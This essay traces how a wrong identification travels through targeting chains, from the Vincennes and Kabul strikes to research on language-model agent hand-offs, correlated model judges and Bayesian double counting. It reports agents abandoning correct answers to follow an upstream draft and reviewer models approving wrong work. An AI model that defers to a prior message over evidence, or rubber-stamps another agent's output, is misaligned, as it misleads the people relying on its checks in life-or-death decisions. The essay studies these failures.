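On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying about 290 people, over the Persian Gulf. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and the ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missiles' impact.

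A well-known explanation concerns a track number, the label that lets ships and operators refer to the same aircraft. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the US Navy's history command, presents it as fact. Vincennes first followed the airliner as track 4474. The computer then matched it to track 4131, the number the frigate Sides was using for the same aircraft, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet far away that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about 4474, somebody answered that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the Navy jet, but Flight 655 was climbing.

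The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports only part of this. Its timeline, based on the ship's data tapes and on witnesses, confirms that Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474 and that the number soon changed to 4131. One or two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for Flight 655, which was flying at about 380, so somebody may have read the wrong aircraft's data.

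But the timeline doesn't record Rogers asking about 4474 or anyone answering him. The inquiry also concluded that no two aircraft had shared Flight 655's number on Link 11, the ships' data link, and that a "track crossover problem did not occur". This rules out only one number standing for two aircraft at once, so a person could still have used an old number after the computer had reassigned it. The tapes can't settle this, because investigators could not recover what Rogers and two of his senior officers did at their consoles.

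The inquiry offered other explanations for the false reports of a descent. An operator may have confused range with altitude, or stress may have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". A supervisor also recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet from the wrong moment, 33 seconds after the missile hit the airliner, as it fell. Cox's version remains plausible, but the inquiry doesn't establish the track number as a cause of the shootdown.

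The inquiry did find a different association error, which produced the F-14 label. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. Both civilian and military aircraft answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The operator responsible for identification selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. But his instrument remained set to receive signals from the airport, because its range setting did not move with the selected aircraft. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the weather that day could have carried the signal to the ship. The operator attributed the code to Flight 655 and announced a possible F-14.

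The ship received that code only once, but the label stayed. An operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen, and radio warnings addressed the airliner as an Iranian fighter. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence later told him that the aircraft was descending. The adviser relied on operators he trusted and did not look at his own display, which showed the aircraft climbing.

Others doubted the label. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the Sides, two crew members identified a routine flight, and their captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft harmless. According to Cox, Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture.

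Reviewers disagreed about how much the mistaken label mattered. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without it the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's own data system, he might not have fired. Crowe may be right about the label alone, but his argument accounts less well for the reports of a descent, since they came from operators who were already convinced they were watching a fighter.

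### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to correct a wrong label, but US forces in Kabul in August 2021 had most of a day and still did not correct one.

On 26 August a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and scores of Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport. Three days later, analysts had intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Khan (2023) recounts in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* that they saw such a car stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound and began to follow it. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. That afternoon a drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car, killing him and nine members of his family.

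The link between the car and the plot was weak. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes the compound as misidentified, and notes that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan and often appears in threat reports. The first error therefore seems to have been misidentifying a place, and the analysts then applied that label to a car because it stopped there. The tracking appears to have worked, since the car that was struck was the one they had followed all day.

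Over about eight hours, the analysts watched Ahmadi do ordinary things. His boss handed him a laptop bag, which matched intelligence about how Islamic State had carried out the airport bombing. He filled large containers with water to take home, where the supply was unreliable, and the analysts thought the containers might hold explosives. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes.

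The strength of the evidence from eight hours of watching a driver depends on the likelihood ratio of each observation, which is how likely an attacker is to do what was seen compared with an innocent driver. Both are about equally likely to collect a bag and carry water, so the ratio is close to 1 and these observations should hardly change the odds that the driver is an attacker. An hour of errands may even lower those odds slightly, since an attacker has other things to do.

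Suppose an attacker is 80 percent as likely as anyone else to spend an hour the way Ahmadi did, and that the hours are independent. Eight such hours multiply the odds of a plot by 0.8⁸, or about a sixth. An analyst who already thinks the driver is an attacker might see something suspicious in every hour and judge each one 1.5 times as likely for an attacker. The same video then multiplies the odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26. These numbers are invented, but whenever the analyst's ratio is on the wrong side of 1, each further hour of surveillance makes the analyst more confident in the error.

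Long observation can correct a wrong label only if the observers accept that some possible sightings would count against it. If seeing the driver with a laptop bag raises the estimated chance of an attack, a day without the bag must lower it. Analysts who would have been just as suspicious of him without the bag have learned nothing from seeing it. Language-model agents face a similar risk when they defer to an earlier message and interpret new records to fit it.

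The public record of how the analysts reasoned is incomplete. Said's team interviewed 29 people and found no violation of law, but its full report is classified, and The Intercept (2021) notes that he did not disclose the specific intelligence that led the drones to Ahmadi. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 redacted pages of a separate military investigation, which the *Times* obtained through a lawsuit. Said stressed that the strike's planners believed they were stopping an imminent attack. He also found that evidence of a child was visible two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

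## What happens to an error when one agent hands its work to the next

The analysts in Kabul could at least watch the Corolla themselves. A language-model agent in the middle of a targeting chain may receive only the text that the previous agent wrote, so its chance of detecting an early mistake depends on what that text still contains.

### One claim in four forms

Suppose an intelligence database holds an old entry on a warehouse. One agent retrieves the entry, another combines it with this week's drone footage, a third writes the case for a strike, and a fourth reviews it.

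| Form | Text | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fact | "12 Canal Street: possible rocket store (one informant, June 2017). May be a grain store." | Nothing yet |
| Inference | "Lorries called at the Canal Street rocket store on four nights this week, so it is active." | The informant, the year, the word "possible" and the grain |
| Prose | "The enemy is resupplying its rocket units from an active depot on Canal Street." | The lorries, and so the difference between what a camera recorded and what an agent concluded |
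| Approved conclusion | "Reviewed. The case is consistent and the depot is a valid military objective." | Any detail that a reader could check against a source |

The lorries are real and the footage is recent, but lorries also go to grain stores, so their visits are weak evidence of rockets. The agent that wrote the inference assumed the site was a rocket store and used the lorries only to show that it was active. Its sentence mentions this week, so a reader can't tell that the claim about rockets dates from 2017.

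Each agent did its job, since a summary has to leave things out and the reviewing agent was right that the text was consistent. But the chain lost provenance, the record of which source each statement comes from and the source's date. Someone who reads the finished prose can only accept it or start the investigation again, whereas the database entry would let them look for the informant or for grain.

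The chain also loses information about uncertainty, for example when matching software or a tracker passes on only its best guess. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an uncertain choice becomes a neat, complete record that later agents rely on too heavily. When the researchers passed on the first model's output with a signal of its uncertainty, overconfidence fell in every model they compared.

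An analyst can't tell from a single confidence score why an identification is in doubt. A score of 60 percent could mean that the informant is unreliable, in which case the analyst needs a second source, or that the picture was blurred, in which case the analyst needs another picture. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) says that a score can also be passed on in a hand-off but lose its connection to the statement it qualified. For example, an 80 percent score for the translation of a text message could end up beside the claim that the sender is a militant.

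Agents can also lose knowledge they worked out for themselves. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents had to discover rules and then pass them to a successor. All six models, from two providers, showed a loss at the hand-off.

### 346 false figures in a chain of four agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured what this kind of rewriting does to false statements in a chain of agents that produced financial reports. A Researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each agent received only the text of the one before it.

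For each of 140 questions with known answers, a program altered two or three figures in the Researcher's output, for a total of 346. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40 percent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's illustration, Boeing's cost of sales appears as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3 percent rise from the false figure, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the report for its sound reasoning.

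Singh and Pawar checked every stage for the false figures in two ways. A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, flagged whatever looked suspicious, without access to the filings. A simple program compared the numbers with the correct values.

| Text examined | Found by the model judge | Found by comparison with correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% |
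| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Detection fell most at the first hand-off, where raw figures became calculations. Anyone with the filing can look up a cost of $71.2 billion, but tracing a false 8.3 percent requires working out which figures went into it. In the final text, both methods missed the same 82 of the 346 figures (23.7 percent).

Some of those 82 may have done no harm. The percentages appear to count all 346 figures at every stage, including any that a later agent had left out. In a separate run without checks, about 39 percent of the figures no longer appeared in the final report. But a conclusion can stay in a report after the figure it was based on has been dropped. The prose about Canal Street, for example, mentions neither the informant nor the lorries.

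Stronger models detected more of the false figures. In the Researcher's raw output, Llama 3 70B found 51.4 percent, GPT-4o 72.0 percent and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0 percent. All three were better at spotting false percentages than false dollar amounts, because a false cost for a large company can be far from the true value and still look normal. Singh and Pawar did not measure Qwen's rate in the final report, but they expect it to fall to between 60 and 65 percent, based on the decline they saw with GPT-4o.

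### Checking early and checking late

In another experiment, Singh and Pawar used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and varied when the comparison program ran.

| When the program checked | False figures that survived | Reports without a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| At every hand-off | 16.2% | 68.6% |

At each hand-off, the program marked the false figures and told the next agent to use corrected ones. The check between the Researcher and the Analyst caught 75.4 percent of the false figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9 percent.

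The later checks used the same tool as the first, so they missed nearly everything that the first had missed, and 23.1 percent of the figures passed all three. Singh and Pawar's formula for survival gives 10.6 percent because it multiplies the shares that escape each check (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893), which assumes that the checks are independent. Actual survival was 16.2 percent, presumably because some of the figures that passed all three checks dropped out of the text anyway.

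The late check had no way to improve the report because no agent came after it to correct the false figures it flagged. Its poor result is therefore not a good measure of how well it could detect them. In the detection experiment, the same kind of program found 67.1 percent of the false figures in the Reviewer's text. An editor who could send the report back could have acted on those findings.

Singh and Pawar also conclude that nearly 90 percent of errors cannot be recovered once they are part of the prose, because the check on the Writer's text caught only 10.7 percent. That number, too, seems to be a share of all 346 figures, only about a quarter of which were still in the text by then. The check caught roughly four in ten of those. The experiment is good evidence for checking early, but weaker evidence that late checks are hopeless.

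Reports scored lower for quality with early checks (3.93 out of 5) than with the late check (4.44). In 87 of 266 cases, the next agent dropped the false figure and left a gap instead of adding the right one. The quality score covered only internal consistency, so gains in accuracy did not raise it. There was one false alarm in the 266 cases.

None of these percentages can be carried over to targeting. Financial figures have exact values, the agents worked in a single line, and the models are old. The checking program also had the right answers, which a targeting chain usually lacks. An army with a correct, current list of what every building was used for would make few errors of this kind. An army without one can compare a claim with the database entry behind it, but a match shows only that the agents copied the entry correctly.

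### When an agent has the right evidence and a wrong message

The later agents in that chain had no filings to consult. An obvious remedy is to give every agent the original evidence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this helps.

One agent drafted an answer with its reasoning, and another, the receiver, gave the final answer. The receiver had all the evidence it needed, such as the relevant passages of text or a description of a database. For each question, the researchers kept the evidence fixed and showed the receiver the original draft, a blank in its place, or a version with the opposite conclusion. They ran the tests in September 2026 on 750 questions from five collections, with five receivers that included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6.

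In 2,667 cases, the receiver answered correctly without a message. When it saw the draft, it got 297 of these (11.1 percent) wrong. Kimi K2.6 did worst, losing 24 of 75 correct answers when it wrote database queries. These totals include cases where the draft was right, so they understate the effect of a wrong draft. In a follow-up limited to wrong drafts, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 of 64 correct answers when it saw the draft and 1 of 64 when it did not. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 10 of 64, and Kimi K2.6 lost 3 of 70.

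Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the lost answers, and in 77 of them the receiver had adopted the draft's particular wrong answer. If the extra text had merely confused the receiver, its errors would have been more varied. On one collection of questions, the receiver's accuracy was 90.8 percent without a message and 96.0 percent with a correct draft, but it fell to 57.0 percent when the researchers corrupted the conclusions of those same drafts.

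One question was which of two film directors was from the United States. According to the evidence, Wayne Wang was born in Hong Kong and W. D. Richter in Connecticut. On its own, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered Richter. When it received a draft that named Wang, it wrote that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang" and then answered Wang "for consistency". The researchers reviewed 60 explanations from DeepSeek and Kimi, and in nearly all of them the model cited relevant evidence but still gave the draft's answer. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had consulted the evidence would have approved those explanations.

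Simple precautions did little. Attributing the draft to an unverified tool instead of a teammate made no clear difference, and neither did telling the receiver that the evidence took precedence. Having the receiver answer before seeing the draft did not protect it either. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and made others worse. The most useful warning named the exact conflict between the draft and the evidence, but somebody must already have found the error to write it.

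Hiding all the drafts would not have solved the problem, because they often helped a receiver answer correctly when it would have failed alone. When the receiver had evidence, the gains and losses from seeing a draft nearly cancelled, with an average effect of −0.6 percentage points. The study covers a single hand-off, questions with one right answer, and evidence that was always sufficient. Evidence in a targeting chain is often incomplete, and the results don't show whether that would make an agent more or less likely to abandon a correct identification.

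### Later agents sometimes repair errors

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a later agent can pass an error on, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Correction was more common than amplification in *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Software split each text into separate claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims with less factual support.

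In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, so on this measure later agents reduced errors. From one agent to the next, they corrected 35.2 percent of the claims that the researchers tracked and weakened another 19.4 percent. They left 21.3 percent of the claims false and made 7.3 percent worse. But factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769, apparently because the agents removed some true details along with the false ones.

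Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. The paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains and Llama 3 70B always wrote third, so the position and the model changed together. When the researchers varied the order, the two kinds of chain that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 when it wrote first. Writing later therefore seemed to help, but by less than the full drop to 0.272.

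Jamshidi and colleagues' agents also had two advantages over those in the financial chain. Each saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were well covered in language models' training data. A model trained on thousands of texts about photosynthesis can correct a false claim about chloroplasts, but its training data is very unlikely to include who uses 12 Canal Street this year.

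A message with a wrong answer can still help. In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave a model five drafts to combine and measured what happened when they removed one. They retested 73 wrong drafts that had seemed to help Google's Gemma, and 34 helped again, while an estimated 11 to 21 might have done so by chance. The evidence was weaker for a second model, and the result for Gemma depended partly on one set of questions.

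In one engineering problem, all five drafts gave wrong answers, but the one that answered 1.73 mm contained a formula that leads to the correct 7.00 mm. The model was right in 13 of 40 attempts with all five drafts and in none of 20 without the draft containing the formula. Removing a different wrong draft instead raised the score to 19 of 20. Gong and colleagues also found 22 cases where a wrong draft helped the receiver, among drafts that Kimi K2.6 wrote for one collection. In 86 percent of those cases, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the draft's reasoning. If an agent passes on only its conclusion, the next agent has no such reasoning to correct.

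How far an error travels depends on the agents and on what passes between them, and developers can measure some of this in advance. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how single agents based on three Qwen models responded to errors in their input. They used the results to predict how errors would affect the final answers of six multi-agent workflows. Their predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed one, where 1 would be a perfect match.

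### Tests on the models of late 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are now at least a generation old. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on programming. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 software projects. Each request started a new conversation, so the agent received the code left by the previous request but had no memory of the earlier work. Hidden tests checked whether each piece of work was correct, and the agent never saw the results.

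The models completed 95 percent of the requests when given one at a time, but only 51 percent of the chains. Opus 5.5 did best, completing 66.7 percent of the chains. A drop like this can occur even if errors don't spread. If 20 requests each had an independent 95 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

After an agent made an error that nobody flagged, the next request failed about twice as often. Some of those requests were harder anyway, but they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' correct code. If the earlier code had passed the tests, it hardly mattered whether a human or an agent had written it.

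Without feedback, stronger models repaired more of their errors, but still a minority. Opus 5.5 repaired 30 percent of newly failing tests at the next request, and Kimi K3 repaired 8 percent. A single message that verification had failed raised these rates to 60 and 28 percent. In a further experiment with two models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as rejecting the work three times without details.

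Using a second model as a reviewer helped little. Cuadron and Gupta asked the ten models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53 percent of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. Newer models program much better than those in the earlier studies, but this evidence suggests they still can't reliably tell whether another agent's finished work is right.

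### What carries over to targeting

None of these studies tested a targeting chain, and most had no people working between the agents. The 11 percent of overridden answers and the 49 percent of unfinished programming chains are therefore not estimates of how often Maven or any other military system goes wrong. A human analyst who knows Canal Street might stop the error at once, but one who has only three minutes might approve it.

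The loss of information generalizes more easily, because it doesn't depend on the subject or the model's quality. If a hand-off contains only the sentence about an active depot, no later agent can recover the year 2017 from it. An agent that can open the original entry might find the date, but Gong and colleagues' results suggest that it may still follow the message after reading the entry. Public descriptions of Maven don't appear to make clear how much of the original record its agents pass to one another.

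Programming also has the advantage that developers can run the code, and even a bare report of failure helped the agents repair their work. But a damage assessment that confirms only that the warehouse on Canal Street collapsed does not show whether it held rockets.

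## Why agreement between steps may add no evidence

Suppose four steps in a targeting chain all classify the warehouse at 12 Canal Street as holding rockets, and all four rely on the same database entry. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond that entry, but an approver might take it as strong confirmation.

### Counting one entry four times

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is simplest when written in odds. Odds of 4 to 1 mean that a claim is four times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 4/5, or 80 percent. The rule is:

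odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In this invented example, an analyst starts with even odds that the warehouse holds rockets, then finds a database entry that describes it as a rocket store. Such an entry is four times as likely to exist if the warehouse holds rockets as if it doesn't, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

Three later steps reread the entry, and each reports that the warehouse fits the description of a rocket store. A program that treats these reports as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 for each one, raising them from 4 to 1 (80 percent) to 256 to 1 (99.6 percent). The correct figure is still 80 percent, because evidence is independent only if its errors come from a different source than those of the evidence already held, and these reports all rely on the same entry.

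The mistake lies in the likelihood ratio for the later reports. Once the analyst has counted the entry, the ratio for a further report has to take the entry as given:

P(report | rockets, entry) / P(report | no rockets, entry)

A step that only rereads the entry will produce the same report whatever the warehouse contains, so the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and the odds do not change. But if the analyst had seen one of the later reports first, it would have multiplied the odds by 4. Someone who examines the reports one at a time can therefore find each one convincing.

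Many real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a second analyst reads the same entry but also knows the district. This analyst would confirm the claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent if it were false. That confirmation has a ratio of 1.5 and raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent.

Double counting does more harm when real evidence against the claim arrives. Suppose a drone films workers loading grain at the warehouse all morning, with no guards in sight. If this scene is 20 times as likely at a grain store as at a rocket store, its likelihood ratio for the rocket claim is 1/20.

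| Probability that the warehouse holds rockets | Entry counted once | Entry counted four times |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drone footage | 80% | 99.6% |
| After the drone footage | 17% | 93% |

An approver shown 17 percent would presumably stop the strike, but one shown 93 percent might dismiss the footage as an oddity. Even a second, independent observation of the same strength would lower the double-counted figure only to 39 percent.

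### The data-processing inequality

The point about rereading holds for any number of steps and any kind of processing. A processed version of a record can't contain more information about the world than the record did, a theorem known in information theory as the data-processing inequality.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the theorem to messages between language-model agents. Let Y be the truth, C the material available to an agent, and M the message it writes from that material. Then:

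Y → C → M, and therefore I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The arrows mean that the message depends on the truth only through the material. I stands for mutual information, the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose half the warehouses in a city hold rockets, and database entries about them are right 80 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 4. Settling whether a given warehouse holds rockets takes one bit of information, and an entry supplies about 0.28 bits. If a later step accidentally reverses the meaning of 5 percent of entries, its output supplies only about 0.22 bits, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 3.3. A step that works only from the entry can at best preserve the 0.28 bits.

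The same limit applies when agents argue with one another. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), Shin shows that if each round of a debate depends only on the text of the previous round, the expected information about the original evidence can't rise. Shin also ran debates about whether evidence supported factual claims. One debate format kept 88 percent of the accuracy a model achieved without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43 percent. A procedure that kept returning to the evidence recovered 98 percent of the original score. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because human raters hardly agreed with one another about how well the evidence supported the reasoning.

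### When a later step does add evidence

The inequality no longer applies if a later step consults a new source, because its message then depends on the truth through that source as well as through the earlier steps. *PACE* (2026) notes that systems of several agents can get around the limit when the agents use external tools or hold different parts of the material. An agent that requests a new drone flight over Canal Street may add a lot of evidence. If it opens a second database, it adds evidence only to the extent that the database isn't a copy of the first.

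A later step can also extract more from a source that an earlier step already used. The inequality limits what an ideal reader could learn from a picture, and real software usually extracts less than that. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) studies a classifier that approaches the ideal one as its training data grow. It proves that with any finite amount of training data, some way of processing the input first makes the classifier more accurate. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information by what an observer with limited computing power can use, and under that definition computation can create information.

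For example, a satellite picture from 2017 might show spilled grain beside a loading bay that the detector of the time missed. If a better detector found the grain today, its report would add evidence because it comes from the picture, not the old label. But any fault in the picture would affect both readings. If the picture shows the wrong warehouse, the better detector will describe that warehouse more accurately without correcting the mistake.

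Dividing the reading among several agents may help for a similar reason. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with several multi-agent designs on questions that required combining facts. When both used the same amount of computation for reasoning, single agents usually did as well or better. But under their theory, teams could do better where a single agent handles long or confusing material badly. A targeting file can run to thousands of pages, so several agents might find more in it than one would, though only what someone had recorded.

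### Do errors multiply along a chain?

People often reason that errors compound along a chain of steps. If five steps each succeed 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all five succeed about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

That calculation works for tasks that can each introduce a new error, such as translating a message, matching a phone to its owner and calculating a coordinate, but not for steps that only reuse an earlier answer. If the identification is right 95 percent of the time and the four later steps add no errors, the strike is aimed at the right target 95 percent of the time.

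The same 95 percent can thus lead to very different results:

| What the five steps do | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|
| Carry out five different tasks with independent errors, all of which must succeed | 77.4% |
| One identifies the target, and four use its answer without making a mistake | 95% |
| Each identifies the target from separate evidence with independent errors, and the majority decides | 99.9% |

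Multiplying errors can therefore make a chain seem either worse or better than it is. It is too pessimistic when the later steps reliably carry forward a good identification. But if an army counts those four steps as independent checks that each catch 95 percent of errors, it would expect a wrong target to get through about three times in ten million (0.05⁵). If the checks use only the first step's output, the actual rate is the first step's own error rate, one in twenty.

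The 95 percent is also the upper limit on the chain's accuracy. Better drafting or faster review can't raise that limit, but halving the identification's error rate raises it to 97.5 percent. If the identification is right only 60 percent of the time, the chain will be right only 60 percent of the time even if every later step is perfect.

Testing each step separately won't expose the problem, because the four later steps would all pass. The steps also won't disagree in the 5 percent of cases where the target is wrong. Independent errors tend to produce conflicts between steps, which give somebody a reason to look again.

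### Two position estimates that are really one

Engineers face the same problem when they combine position estimates from several sensors, a task they call sensor fusion. Suppose two sensors locate a truck, each with a typical error of 10 metres. If their errors are independent, the best combination gives each estimate a weight of one over its squared error:

1/P = 1/10² + 1/10²

Here P, the squared error of the combined estimate, is 50, so the typical error falls to √50, or about 7.1 metres. But if the second estimate is a copy of the first, the true error is still 10 metres and the system wrongly reports 7.1. With a hundred copies it would report an error of 1 metre.

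In a network of drones and ground stations, a station can receive its own earlier estimate back from a neighbour and treat it as new evidence. Engineers call this rumour propagation. Estimates can also share errors without being copies of each other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of two streams of measurements that rely on the same map.

The correlation ρ measures how closely the errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for copies. If two estimates each have an error of 10 metres, their average has an error of 10 × √((1 + ρ)/2) metres. This gives 7.1 metres for a correlation of 0, 8.7 for 0.5 and 10 for 1. An engineer who knows the correlation can correct for it, but it is often unknown.

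A method called covariance intersection avoids the need to know. For a position along a single line, its formula is:

1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

P_A and P_B are the squared errors of the two estimates, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the system chooses to make P as small as possible. Because the two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to 1, the system never counts the same information twice. If both estimates have errors of 10 metres, the combined error is also 10 metres, whatever the weight. If one error is 10 metres and the other 8, the method uses only the estimate with the smaller error.

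This caution reduces precision. If the two 10-metre estimates really were independent, the system could have reported an uncertainty of 7.1 metres instead of 10. A circle with a 10-metre radius covers twice the area of one with a 7.1-metre radius, so in a dense neighbourhood it may contain twice as many houses.

Covariance intersection can still improve on both sensors when they are accurate in different directions. If one has an error of 5 metres east to west and 20 metres north to south, and the other has the reverse, the method gives an error of about 6.9 metres in each direction, compared with 4.9 if the system assumes independence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to not knowing the correlation, and treats it as a reason to measure it. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues,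 proves that no other method gives a tighter guaranteed bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, though a better method may exist for three or more.

A similar rule for yes-or-no claims is to average the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead of adding them. Four reports with likelihood ratios of 4 each then have a combined ratio of 4 instead of 256. The rule has the same drawback, since it also gives 4 when the reports are independent and the correct ratio is 256.

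Neither rule corrects a wrong input. Covariance intersection relies on each sensor's stated error being accurate. If both estimates are centred on the wrong house with a stated accuracy of 10 metres, the combined estimate will be centred there too, with the same stated accuracy.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

An army might ask several language models to check an identification. Several studies since 2025 have found that models from different companies make mistakes on many of the same cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they made mistakes on different cases.

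Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

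Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula follows from the same reasoning as the one for two position estimates. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise finds that when errors are positively correlated, some error remains however large the committee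 is.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 99.99 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors.

Better models do not necessarily solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and their three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

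Choosing models from different companies made little difference in that study. Six frontier models were worth 1.9 independent votes, and adding five smaller open-weight models, which made different mistakes, raised this to 3.8. But the small models were also wrong more often, so the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second, harder collection, the mixed panel did best. Adding a checker that errs independently therefore may not improve the decision if the checker is poor.

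Study results also differ on whether a panel beats its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes on online shopping data, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

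People's errors are correlated too, though apparently less than those of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If that difference holds for targeting, replacing three human reviewers with three models would make the reviews less independent, even if each model was more accurate than the person it replaced.

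One remedy is to replace a model's vote with the result of a different procedure. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested this with a panel of seven models, and accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on cases the panel had decided by four votes to three. But an error shared by all seven models would produce a unanimous decision, which one changed vote can't overturn, so a photograph that shows a school should count for more than one vote in seven.

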